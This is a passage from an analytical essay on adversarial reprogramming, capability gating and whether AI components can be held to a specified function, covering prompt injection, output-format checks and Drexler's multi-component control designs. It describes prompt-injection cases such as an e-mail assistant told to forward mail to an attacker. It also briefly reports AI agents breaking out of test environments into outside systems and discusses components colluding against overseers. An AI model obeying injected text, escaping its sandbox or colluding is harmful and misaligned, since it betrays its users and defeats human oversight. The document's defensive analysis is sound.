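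### How much an untrained network can do

Five of the six untrained networks in the last column of the table did badly. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that this was due to something mundane, such as badly scaled random weights, rather than training being essential, and later work supports them.

In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, Englert and Lazić (2022) repeated the digit experiment with six untrained networks. These networks contain normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the numbers passing through them using averages recorded during training. Without training there are no recorded averages and the layers have no effect, so Englert and Lazić ran one batch of 50 random images through each network to set the averages, then froze everything. They also blended each digit faintly into the whole pattern instead of placing it in the centre. Five networks reached between 88.8% and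 91.8% accuracy, and the sixth, a version of ResNet V2 152, reached 72.0%.

These results are less impressive than they look. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021) reports that a linear classifier working directly on the pixels gets about 92% on the same digits. An untrained network with a learned pattern may therefore add little to what a weighted sum of pixels can do. The trained ImageNet classifiers got 95% or more, so they contributed something, even on the shuffled digits.

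For a simple kind of network, Englert and Lazić proved that reprogramming works with random weights. The network has one layer of neurons, each of which outputs zero or a positive number, and it adds these up with a plus or minus sign. A positive total means class A and a negative total means class B. Suppose it has three neurons:

| Neuron | Contribution for class A | Contribution for class B |
|---|---|---|
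| First | +1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | −1 |
| Third | −2 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

The total is the same for both classes, so the network can't tell them apart. If the program adds a pattern to the input that keeps the third neuron at zero, the totals become +1 and −1, and the network classifies correctly. The proof does this on a large scale, suppressing the neurons that work against the new task and leaving the helpful ones alone. Such a pattern exists if the network has no more neurons than input values. As the input gets larger, the expected accuracy can come arbitrarily close to 100% on the two-class tasks studied.

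Much of the result comes from the program, because whoever calculates it has to know every weight in the network and the new task. But the program is the same for every input, so the network has to respond differently to the two classes.

Englert and Lazić also found a case in which training prevents reprogramming. If the two training classes are very cleanly separated and training continues indefinitely, every neuron that remains active lines up with one of two directions. For half of the possible directions of a new task, no program then does much better than guessing. However, the proof assumes that someone fixed the meaning of the two outputs before seeing the task. Swapping the labels afterwards moves the task into the other half, which the proof doesn't cover. Englert and Lazić did not test this effect on realistic networks, so it is only a hint that narrow training could make a network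 less flexible.

### Newer results and the importance of access

Researchers now use reprogramming mostly to adapt a model with little computation. In *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, Ye, Chen and Liu (2026) clarify the method's limits for a classifier that returns only its top label. The change to the input determines which of the original labels the classifier can return, and the change to the output gives those labels new meanings. For example, if a frame makes the classifier answer "ostrich" to both a 3 and an 8, no relabelling can separate them. Ye and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed to learn a good combination of the two changes grows with the sum of two terms, one for each change.

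A frozen network's original outputs may already contain much of what a new task requires. *You Only Reprogram Once* (2026) reports that a single pass over the examples can be enough if one models the network's responses well, whereas recent methods commonly adjusted the input pattern over hundreds of passes. This suggests that much of the performance comes from features the network had already learned, though the better model of its responses also contributes, and that is extra computation outside the network. Changing the input remains useful when the responses don't distinguish the new categories well enough.

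Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, measured how much access matters. They adapted CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, to ten collections of images, with 16 labelled examples per category:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP without reprogramming | 57.2% |
| BlackVIP, which sees only CLIP's outputs | 62.9% |
| Reprogramming with access to the weights | 74.4% |

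All three cases used the same weights and architecture, so the difference is in programmability. BlackVIP has to estimate the effect of each change by trying small random changes, and it called the model about 754 million times in total. Even with full access, reprogramming lowered accuracy on pictures of food from 85.9% to 81.6%, though it raised accuracy on satellite images from 47.9% to 90.9%.

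On GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model that is now well behind the frontier, BlackVIP gained only 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's robustness to small changes in the image. Their own method gained 27.8%, but it asked GPT-4o about each training image once, trained part of a local model to imitate the answers, and reprogrammed the local model. The larger gain therefore doesn't show that anyone reprogrammed GPT-4o. BlackVIP's small gain isn't evidence that GPT-4o lacked the ability either, since a user can change its task much more easily by typing a request.

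*Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025) groups learned input patterns with ordinary written prompts, because both give a fixed network a new function by changing its input and how people interpret its output. Unlike a learned pattern, which needs only a network that responds in usable ways, a written prompt depends on the model's existing understanding of language.

### A language model applied to pictures and proteins

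Lu and colleagues froze the layers that do most of the computation in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained a new input layer, a new output layer, and the numbers that mark each token's position or rescale values inside the network, which together made up about 0.1% of the parameters. They then gave the model seven tasks with no natural language in them, such as recognising pictures and predicting the folded shape of a protein.

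This goes further than adversarial reprogramming, which changes no weights. With only the output layer trained, the model recognised 23% of handwritten digits. Training the rescaling numbers as well, a small change inside the network, raised this to 96%. But the frozen attention layers still handled all communication between tokens, so the newly trained parts could not by themselves compare one part of a picture with another.

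Lu and colleagues also tried GPT-2's architecture with random weights, and then with random weights that matched the average and spread of GPT-2's trained weights in each layer. The second set keeps the scale of the trained weights but discards whatever GPT-2 learned about language.

| Task | Frozen GPT-2 | Random weights | Random weights on GPT-2's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a half-hidden string of bits | 100% | 75.8% | 100% |
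| Comparing two strings of bits (XOR) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Evaluating nested list operations | 38.4% | 34.3% | 37.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 91.7% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 68.2% | 61.7% | 56.5% |
| CIFAR-10, one grey pixel at a time | 38.6% | 36.1% | 33.1% |
| Protein folds | 12.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |

On the bit strings, lists and digits, the right scale recovers most or all of the advantage of pretraining (the initial training on text), though it makes results worse on the photographs. So GPT-2 probably learned something from text that helps with photographs, but much of its advantage on the other tasks may come from well-scaled numbers.

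The paper's most striking claim was that the mostly frozen model could match a transformer trained entirely on the new task. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, found that this depended on the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the weights. Lu and colleagues had used the same rate for almost everything, and it happened to be just below the point where full training breaks down. Rothermel and colleagues tried a wide range of rates on four of the tasks and reported the best result for each model. They also fixed an error in the list task, where the software had made long questions unsolvable by cutting them off and dropping the closing brackets.

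| Model | Lists | Digits | Photographs | Photographs, pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, pretrained on text | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Fully trained, random start | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Fully trained, pretrained start | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

Full training performed best on every task, by a wide margin on all but the digits. The frozen pretrained model still beat the frozen random one each time, so the finding that pretraining on text helps with other data still held. On the digits, however, the pretrained model's advantage over the random one shrank from 6.3 points to half a point.

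A similar argument continues over forecasting, where researchers feed time series such as electricity demand into language models. *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a pretrained language model gave no significant advantage over training the same design from random weights. In *Discrete Prototypical Memories for Federated Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), models trained on the task beat a frozen GPT-2 in 20 of 28 comparisons, despite having about a tenth as many parameters on average. However, *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) finds that a language model fine-tuned on time series reuses internal directions it learned from text. These findings are compatible, because a network can reuse what it learned from text and still forecast no better than one trained from scratch.

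Frozen random models, like those in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, show how much the trained input and output layers can contribute. A good result from a frozen trained network is therefore weak evidence about what it learned in its original training, unless someone has run the same test on a frozen random network.

### Assistants that did other people's work

Users can put commercial assistants to unplanned uses just by asking, without a learned pattern or new input layer. In January 2024, the BBC reported that a customer of the parcel company DPD, looking for a missing parcel, had got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless the chatbot was. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the service. A month earlier, according to Business Insider, a Chevrolet dealership's sales chatbot in California wrote a Python program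 to solve a fluid dynamics problem when a visitor to the dealership's website asked for one.

The customers supplied very little of the computation. Their short requests in English contained neither a poem nor an algorithm, whereas the frame that made Inception V3 read digits consisted of about 266,000 numbers, which the experimenters found using the network's weights. The dealership's chatbot ran on ChatGPT, a general model that could already write programs, with a sales assistant's instructions added. Neither chatbot had to adapt features learned for parcels or cars.

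The two incidents show that a product can have a narrow purpose while the model behind it keeps its general abilities. They can't show how often chatbots go beyond that purpose, because chatbots that stay on task don't make the news. Both incidents involved models that are now obsolete, and newer assistants may follow their operators' instructions more reliably. The consequences were mostly embarrassing, since both chatbots only produced text.

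### Hiding an ability and removing it

Switching off the chatbot was a crude remedy, because a company would usually prefer to keep the parcel service and remove only the ability to write poetry. The company can put a filter around the model, train the model to refuse, or try to make it forget, which researchers call unlearning. A filter leaves the ability intact. Unlearning is meant to remove it, but *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) cites repeated findings that unlearning suppresses knowledge without erasing it, and that others can recover the knowledge by further training or by examining the model's internal state.

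Vanagas and colleagues tested a different method on two small language models, Qwen3 and SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters each. They rewrote many of each model's weight matrices as an ordered series of components and trained the model to keep working when some later components were missing. An operator can then choose how many components each of these matrices uses. Qwen3 has 84 such matrices with ten levels each, which gives 10⁸⁴ possible settings. An operator could use the same weights to give an anonymous user one setting and a vetted specialist another.

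They looked for settings that would lower the model's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity without changing its scores on other subjects. Before measuring anything, they divided every set of questions in half. They searched for settings using one half and looked at the other only once, under a preregistered plan. Held-out questions matter because a search through many settings will find some that look good by luck.

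The results for Qwen3, in percentage points, show how much luck there was:

| Target of the restriction | Score removed, search half | Score removed, held-out half | Original score above guessing, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 | 3.8 | 40.1 |
| Chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 | 22.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 | −1.0 | 16.6 |

The biology restriction removed less than a tenth of the model's above-chance score, and the cybersecurity restriction slightly raised the score it was supposed to lower. The restrictions also weren't very selective. On the held-out questions, the cybersecurity restriction lowered biology scores by 3.8 points and chemistry scores by 4.9, almost exactly as much as the biology restriction did. All three restrictions had seemed to improve scores in related college subjects on the search half of the questions, but they lowered them by 0.6 to 2.3 points on the held-out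 half.

SmolLM2 had similar trouble. Its chemistry restriction removed 7.4 points on the search half and added 4.1 on the held-out half.

Vanagas and colleagues tested whether a restriction had removed knowledge from Qwen3 or only hidden it. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to read the right answer from the model's internal state. If the model's answers get worse but the probe's don't, the knowledge is still there. For comparison, they scrambled the answer letters after the unrestricted model had finished computing, which hides the answer without removing anything. On a scale where this scrambling scores 100%, the held-out results were 13% for biology, 7% for chemistry and −5% for cybersecurity. Vanagas and colleagues conclude that the restrictions removed ability rather than masking it.

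This conclusion applies only to the small part of the score that disappeared. Most of the knowledge remained, and the probes could still detect it in the model's final layer. A linear probe can also miss information stored in a more complicated form. The chemistry probe was poor even on the unrestricted model, scoring 34.3% when the model itself scored 47.8%. The removal is also reversible, since the operator's copy of the weights still contains the missing components and turning the dials back up restores them.

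An operator may need to apply several restrictions to the same user. In 102 of 180 comparisons on the search half, a combination removed less of an ability than one of its restrictions did alone, so combining restrictions often seemed to weaken them. On the held-out half this happened in only 35 comparisons, and combining restrictions made them stronger on average. Vanagas and colleagues had also hoped to detect hidden knowledge from the way restrictions combined. The correlation they predicted was 0.88 on the search half but −0.39 and not statistically significant on the held-out half, so they reported that the detector had failed.

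The damage to useful abilities was more persistent. In SmolLM2, no single restriction changed the score in unrelated subjects such as philosophy and international law by more than 1.6 points. All three together lowered it by 17.1 points on the held-out questions, nearly the same as on the search half. In Qwen3, the three together lowered the score in those subjects by 3.7 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

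The paper's explanation is that a multiple-choice score doesn't show how close the model came to a wrong answer. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.0, and each of two restrictions reduces the lead by 0.6. Either one alone leaves a lead of 0.4, so the score doesn't change. Together they reduce the lead to −0.2, and the model gets the question wrong. If every question were like this, two restrictions that each left the score unchanged would together reduce it to zero. No formula can therefore predict the combined damage from the separate scores, so an operator has to test each combination that users will get.

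The method also assumes that users can only send questions and read answers. Vanagas and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to retrain the weights could undo a restriction. Their measurements are averages over fixed sets of questions, so they don't cover a user who keeps rephrasing one question until the model answers it.

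## Can an expressive AI component be held to a specified function?

Someone who has read about accidental computers and reprogrammed networks might doubt that a company can keep a parcel chatbot to parcels at all. The argument for this view has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A useful general component can compute far more than its task needs.
2. Some inputs make it compute those other things.
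3. Someone will find such inputs, or the component itself will.
4. The results can have effects outside the component.
5. A specification of the component's task therefore doesn't limit what the component does.

Whether this is right depends on what the company wants to claim. It might claim that:

- the chatbot *can* compute only answers about parcels, however anyone sets it up or words a request;
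- the chatbot *will* compute only such answers, because it follows the company's instructions whatever a customer types, though the same weights could write poetry under other instructions;
- the surrounding system *permits* only the effects of a parcel service, such as a new delivery date, whatever the chatbot computes.

The first claim is true of a pocket calculator, since no series of key presses makes it write a poem. It isn't true of a general language model, but the second claim would be if the model's refusals never failed. The third claim is about the software around the model.

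### Does a narrow task produce a narrow component?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that an expressive AI component can usually be held to a specified function. He expected general intelligence to come from a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, rather than from one agent that does everything. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described agents as just one kind of product that such a collection could supply.

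Drexler's main reason was that abilities irrelevant to a system's task use computation and contribute nothing, so optimisation removes them if developers take that computation into account. He compared such systems to race cars, which can't carry a load of passengers, and buses, which will never set a speed record. Likewise, he wrote, an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's route.

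Language models turned out to be general instead. A parcel company would have to pay to train a narrow model, whereas a general model is already on sale and its developer spreads the cost over many customers. Keeping the abilities the company doesn't need is cheaper than removing them. Drexler has since acknowledged that he expected specialised systems, and that a single general technology came to provide many different services. His argument still applies where developers optimise for one bounded task and take the cost of computation into account, but most chatbots aren't made that way.

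Even strong optimisation removes only capabilities that use resources. Untrained networks could run a universal rule table once they had a suitable codebook, so that kind of expressiveness comes with the network and uses no extra resources. Strong optimisation is more likely to remove knowledge, such as how to write software.

Drexler's argument about information holds up better. A system can't reveal information that was absent from both its training and its inputs. It may be able to infer some of what is missing, but only within limits, since nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from physics alone. A parcel chatbot that was trained without customer records and receives only the logged-in customer's record can't look up another customer's address, however clever the request. This holds however expressive the network is, and nobody has to understand how the network works to rely on it.

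He also suggested giving a system outside tools during training. If an efficient tool already provides an ability, training puts little pressure on the system to develop that ability internally, and people can monitor its calls to the tool. For example, a system that organises food production would normally call services for cooking and delivery, so a call to a service for making nerve poisons might trigger a warning. But a model that has already learned chemistry from general text may not need to call such a service, so this method works best for systems trained with the tools from the start.

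### Instructions and data in one channel

The second premise, that some inputs will make the component do things outside its specified function, is easy to support for current chatbots. Customers got DPD's chatbot to write a poem and a car dealership's to write software, just by asking. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), security technologist Bruce Schneier explained why this is hard to prevent.

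In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an American pay phone could make free calls. John Draper found that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced the right note. Callers' voices and the network's commands travelled on the same line, so even if AT&T changed the tones or tried to keep them secret, callers could always try another sound. The problem ended only when a new system, standardized in the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel.

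A language model likewise receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's text in a single string. Schneier describes an e-mail assistant that receives a message telling it to forward three interesting e-mails to an attacker and then delete them. The assistant is supposed to read messages, and when it reads this one, it follows the instructions inside. This is called prompt injection. Schneier argues that people can stop individual prompt injections once they know about them, but can't block the whole class because there are infinitely many possible attacks.

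Attacks on a language model are hard to block because the model doesn't separate instructions from other text, not because there are so many possible attacks. There are also infinitely many ways to smuggle a command into a database query, and programmers block them by sending the query and the customer's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as part of a command. In 2024, Schneier saw no comparable separation for language models, though he thought a researcher might find one someday. A model has to interpret a customer's text to answer it, and it uses the same mechanism to interpret the operator's instructions.

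He describes language models as modifying themselves in response to data, which is true of training but not of prompting. A prompt works like the string on a universal machine's tape, which selects a computation but leaves the machine unchanged.

Prompt injection also differs from a software exploit in that it needs no programming error. NSO's attack on iPhones relied on a counter that wrapped round, which Apple could fix. In prompt injection, the model applies its weights to the text in the usual way and produces a likely continuation, so there is no missing check for a programmer to add. In this respect a prompt is more like the drawing that runs Rule 110, which follows the published rules of its format.

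A prompt also does not put the model into a weird state in Dullien's sense, because there is no intended machine to compare a trained network with. Its developers have training examples and perhaps written guidelines, but no list of intended states and transitions, and usually no source program of the kind Paykin and colleagues use as their standard.

The security property is the part of Dullien's account that remains usable. A company can write down "never send a customer an address from another customer's record" precisely enough for a program to check. It would struggle to do the same for "stay on the subject of parcels". A customer might ask whether the snow will delay a delivery, or how to pack a violin, and reasonable people could disagree about which answers stay on the subject.

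A general language model is also much easier to put to other uses than a weird machine, because it gives a sensible reply to almost any request in plain English. Most inputs to a weird machine crash the program, so the attacker has to search for the few that do something useful.

### What a harmful computation needs

A universal component adds little danger if its user has to supply all the knowledge. An attacker could use Rule 110 or the Llama 4 rule table to plan a burglary only after somebody had written the planning program.

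| Component | What it can compute | Knowledge of other tasks | How people program it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 | Anything | None | With Cook's compiler |
| JBIG2 decoder | Any calculation that fits in the file's list of commands | None | With thousands of drawing commands |
| Random network in a loop | Anything | None | With a trained codebook |
| General language model in a loop | Anything, as shown for Llama 4 | A great deal | With a request in English |

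The last row describes the dangerous case, because training gives the model knowledge that its user may lack. A company worried about misuse therefore learns more by testing what its chatbot knows than by proving that the chatbot is Turing complete.

Developers can also reduce knowledge or programmability without reducing expressiveness. Removing knowledge has proved difficult, and the effects in capability-gated models were small and poorly targeted. Training a model to refuse reduces programmability because users must then search for a wording that works. If one in 100,000 hostile messages succeeds and the service receives 1,000 of them a day, it fails about once every hundred days. If the search were a hundred times harder, it would fail about once every 27 years. That rate might be acceptable for writing poems and still be much too risky for making bank transfers.

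The third premise is therefore a prediction about how hard people will look for inputs that work and how hard those inputs are to find. The prediction is safe for a public chatbot and an easy request, but it may well be wrong for a small model with little knowledge or a service that few people can reach. However, attackers can share a wording that works, so a hundred failed attempts by different people are weak evidence of what will happen after one success.

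### What Rice's theorem rules out

Several papers argue that computability theory makes it impossible to replace testing with a proof that a chatbot will never leave its function. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can determine in advance, for every AI system, whether that system would harm people. Like the proof of Rice's theorem, it works by showing that such a program would also solve the halting problem.

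The title overstates what this proof shows. The proof rules out a guard that releases every harmless program and holds back every harmful one, but it doesn't rule out a guard that also holds back some harmless programs, as the Linux verifier does, or one that releases nothing.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, states that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive general AI while being infallible, complete and tractable at once. An infallible method never approves an unsafe system, a complete one approves every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a reasonable time. A designer can give up any of these properties. Testing is not infallible, the Linux verifier is not complete, and trying every possible input is not tractable.

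Gumbau Mezquita uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to argue that Rice's theorem still matters even though real computers are finite. Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns statements in first-order logic, the logic of "for every" and "there exists". No algorithm can determine for every such statement whether it is true in all finite structures. One can check any particular finite structure, but there is always a larger one. A certificate that must cover hardware of every finite size therefore meets the same obstacle as one that covers unlimited memory.

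A parcel company doesn't need a certificate like that, because it only wants to know about its one model, which has fixed weights and a maximum input length. Neither theorem prevents it from finding out. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the input has L bits, the company can try all 2ᴸ inputs. But this is impractical, since a message of just 100 characters, at eight bits each, allows 2⁸⁰⁰ possibilities, a number with 241 digits.

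Verifying a finite computer by going through every state takes a much bigger computer, which would need a still bigger one to verify it, and so on. Melo and colleagues also suggest that this applies to verifying any finite computer, but a proof can cover a whole class of states in one step. This is how ordinary computers can check the correctness proof for seL4, the verified operating-system kernel. Rice's theorem does not rule out proving something about a particular neural network, but neural networks lack a proof like seL4's because they are large, hard to analyse and usually have no exact specification.

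### Building from parts that already have a proof

In *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, Branwen draws a similar lesson from accidental computers, arguing that "secure systems have to be built by construction" because it is hard to restrict a system after it has become too powerful. Training a general model and then teaching it to refuse some requests is the opposite approach.

Melo and colleagues describe how AI systems might be made acceptable by construction. They define a judge, a function J(i, o) that returns 1 if output o is acceptable for input i and 0 if it isn't. Designers would start with a few basic models and operations that they have proved acceptable, and combine them only in ways that they have proved to preserve acceptability. Every system built this way would be acceptable, and there would be infinitely many of them. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because nobody has to decide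 whether an arbitrary program is acceptable.

The method works well for halting. An ordinary neural network consists of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. Each operation takes a fixed time, so a network with a finite number of layers does too, and it always stops.

It is much less clear that the method works for safety. Helpful and harmful networks use the same additions and multiplications, so a designer can't establish safety by approving the operations. Approving larger components has a related problem. A component that looks up customers' addresses and one that sends messages may each be harmless, but together they can send a customer's address to a stranger. Melo and colleagues avoid this by requiring that components be combined in ways that preserve the property, but they don't supply any such ways for a property as complicated as good behaviour in conversation.

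Their more practical proposal is a filter. The system runs the model M, shows the result to the judge, and replaces it with a safe reply o⁺ if the judge objects:

F(i) = M(i) if J(i, M(i)) = 1, and o⁺ otherwise

The filtered system F always gives an output that the judge accepts, however little anyone knows about M. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. The network may output 1.3, which is not a valid probability, so the designer adds a step that limits every output to between 0 and 1. But the network can still give a picture of a dog a score of 0.99, because the judge checks only the range.

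The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the judge. For a parcel chatbot, the judge would have to contain the specification that the company found hard to write, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining it is the main difficulty. The company could use another language model as the judge, but as Schneier notes, it would then have to protect that model from prompt injection too.

Loops cause further problems. A language model in a chatbot stops because its operator limits the length of each reply. An agent, a program that calls the model repeatedly and acts on its replies, may never stop. The judge also sees only one output at a time, so it might correctly approve the cancellation of one parcel and go on approving cancellations until the agent has cancelled a thousand.

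Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They would also like there to be few enough final states, perhaps 32, for specialists to examine each one. The step limit is useful, but a harmful action may need only a few steps, and the limit could be very high. They give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable time, which would be about 38 million years at a billion steps a second.

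They published the work in a journal as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). The preprint had made a weaker claim, that halting makes alignment decidable without guaranteeing it. Even this needs a further condition, because other properties of programs that always halt can still be undecidable, as total languages show. If the inputs also have a maximum length, as in Melo and colleagues' example of a neural network, the question becomes decidable by testing every input. For any realistic length, such exhaustive testing again involves the number with 241 digits.

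### Rules for what leaves the model

The actions a parcel service may take are easier to specify than the computations its chatbot may perform. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (2025), von Hippel and Miyazono argue for checking a model's outputs against formal rules, the approach language-theoretic security takes to files and network messages. They focus on structured outputs, which have a fixed format that other software can read, and on tool calls, in which the model's text makes a program act, for example by searching a database. At Maitai, a company that hosts and routes language models, about 21% of requests involved structured outputs and 33% involved tool calls.

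Suppose the chatbot can change a delivery date by naming a parcel and a day. Ordinary software checks that the parcel belongs to the logged-in customer and that the day is one of the next 14. If the customer has two parcels, the software will accept only 28 calls. An engineer could read all of them, even though the model might receive more possible messages than anyone could count. The limit holds even if the model is universal, misinterprets the customer's request, or has its output completely controlled by an attacker.

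Designers therefore have some control over the fourth premise, that the results can have effects. The dangerous designs give the model a broad tool where a narrow one would do. Von Hippel and Miyazono mention systems that run any database command a model writes, so an attacker who controls the model's text also controls the database. Von Hippel and Miyazono would instead make the command conform to a small, safe part of the database language before it runs, or enforce a policy such as "this tool never deletes anything".

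A developer can enforce the format while the model is writing. At each step, a small machine with a stack works out which tokens could come next in a valid output, and the program blocks all the others. If the format requires a whole number for someone's age, the model can't write "unknown" there. Within its narrow scope, this establishes the strongest of the three claims, since the model can produce only valid outputs. In many products, the developer only asks the model to follow the format and deals with errors afterwards.

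The software that reads these outputs could also be attacked. Von Hippel and Miyazono warn that developers often write it piecemeal, to meet demand for new features, and run it alongside the rest of the application without isolating it. An attacker could use a prompt to make the model produce text that exploits a fault in that software. The model would then be one step in an ordinary exploit, as iMessage was when it delivered NSO's file to the image decoder. Generating a checker from a description of the format, as Microsoft does with EverParse, would remove many such faults.

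Von Hippel and Miyazono admit that their evidence about industry practice is anecdotal. They surveyed five start-up founders, none of whom let AI systems change running software on their own. Another founder described a riskier arrangement in which a language model rewrote the company's program when it failed, and the new version went into use automatically if it worked on the input that had caused the failure. This check specifies the program's behavior on only one input and places no limit on what the new code does with any other.

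Formal rules still allow bad choices. All 28 calls are permissible, but only one may be what the customer wanted, so the company might ask the customer to confirm the date. The rules also don't cover what the chatbot tells people. Schneier mentions a dealership's chatbot that someone tricked into offering a car for $1. The chatbot needed no tool to make the offer, because a statement from a company's representative can have effects by itself. The company could announce that only its checkout page sets prices, which would move the decision to software it can specify. Bad advice that a customer believes would be harder to deal with.

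Generated software is a more favourable case, because a model can write a proof along with the code. A small program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the model, however much else it can compute. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects this to make software far more reliable. In 2025, Von Hippel and Miyazono considered it an open question whether AI systems could consistently prove anything substantial about software. The checker also has to be correct, and someone still has to state what the code should do.

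### When the component looks for a way out

These defences assume that the danger comes from whoever supplies the input. That was true of the JBIG2 decoder, where NSO's engineers looked for the way out of its process. But a capable model that can run commands may itself search for faults in its container while pursuing a task. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI agents under test had broken into outside organisations' systems, in one case involving hundreds of agents.

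In Dullien's game, an outsider attacks a program by sending it inputs. An AI agent in a sandbox can take the outsider's role, attacking the sandbox and trying many inputs quickly. The sandbox then has to withstand a skilled attacker even if every customer is honest. Engineers can still verify the sandbox or give it fewer functions to attack, but they can't count on the agent to be passive.

On Drexler's later account, a system as a whole can be trustworthy even if none of its components is. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he proposes organising the components like the departments of an institution. Some systems propose plans and others criticise them. People choose a plan, specialised systems carry out small parts of it within a budget, and other systems watch for problems. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he adds that each part should have defined authority and resources.

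The parts might collude against the people in charge. Drexler argues that designers can prevent this by using many different systems with opposing roles, restricting communication between them, and giving each one little information about the wider situation. He also lists conditions that make collusion easier, including few systems, similar histories and free communication.

Many products meet some of the conditions on that second list because running several copies of one model is cheaper than buying or training several different ones. Copies can fail together even without colluding. Suppose three checkers each miss one bad output in 100. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same bad output only once in a million. If they are copies that make exactly the same mistakes, together they still miss one in 100, and a prompt that gets a bad output past one of them gets it past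 the other two.

Combining parts can also produce behaviour that none of them has alone. Drexler acknowledged in 2019 that some configurations of stable, well-optimised components might behave in unexpected and problematic ways. He expected developers to notice and avoid these configurations, and considered this easier than confining a single powerful agent that modifies itself. He may be right, but developers would still need a security property for the whole system as well as one for each part.

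His proposal also depends on people choosing to build this way. A company may prefer one agent with broad access because it is quicker to set up and needs less supervision. An expressive model doesn't require that access, but if the company grants it, restricting the model's task afterwards won't compensate for it.
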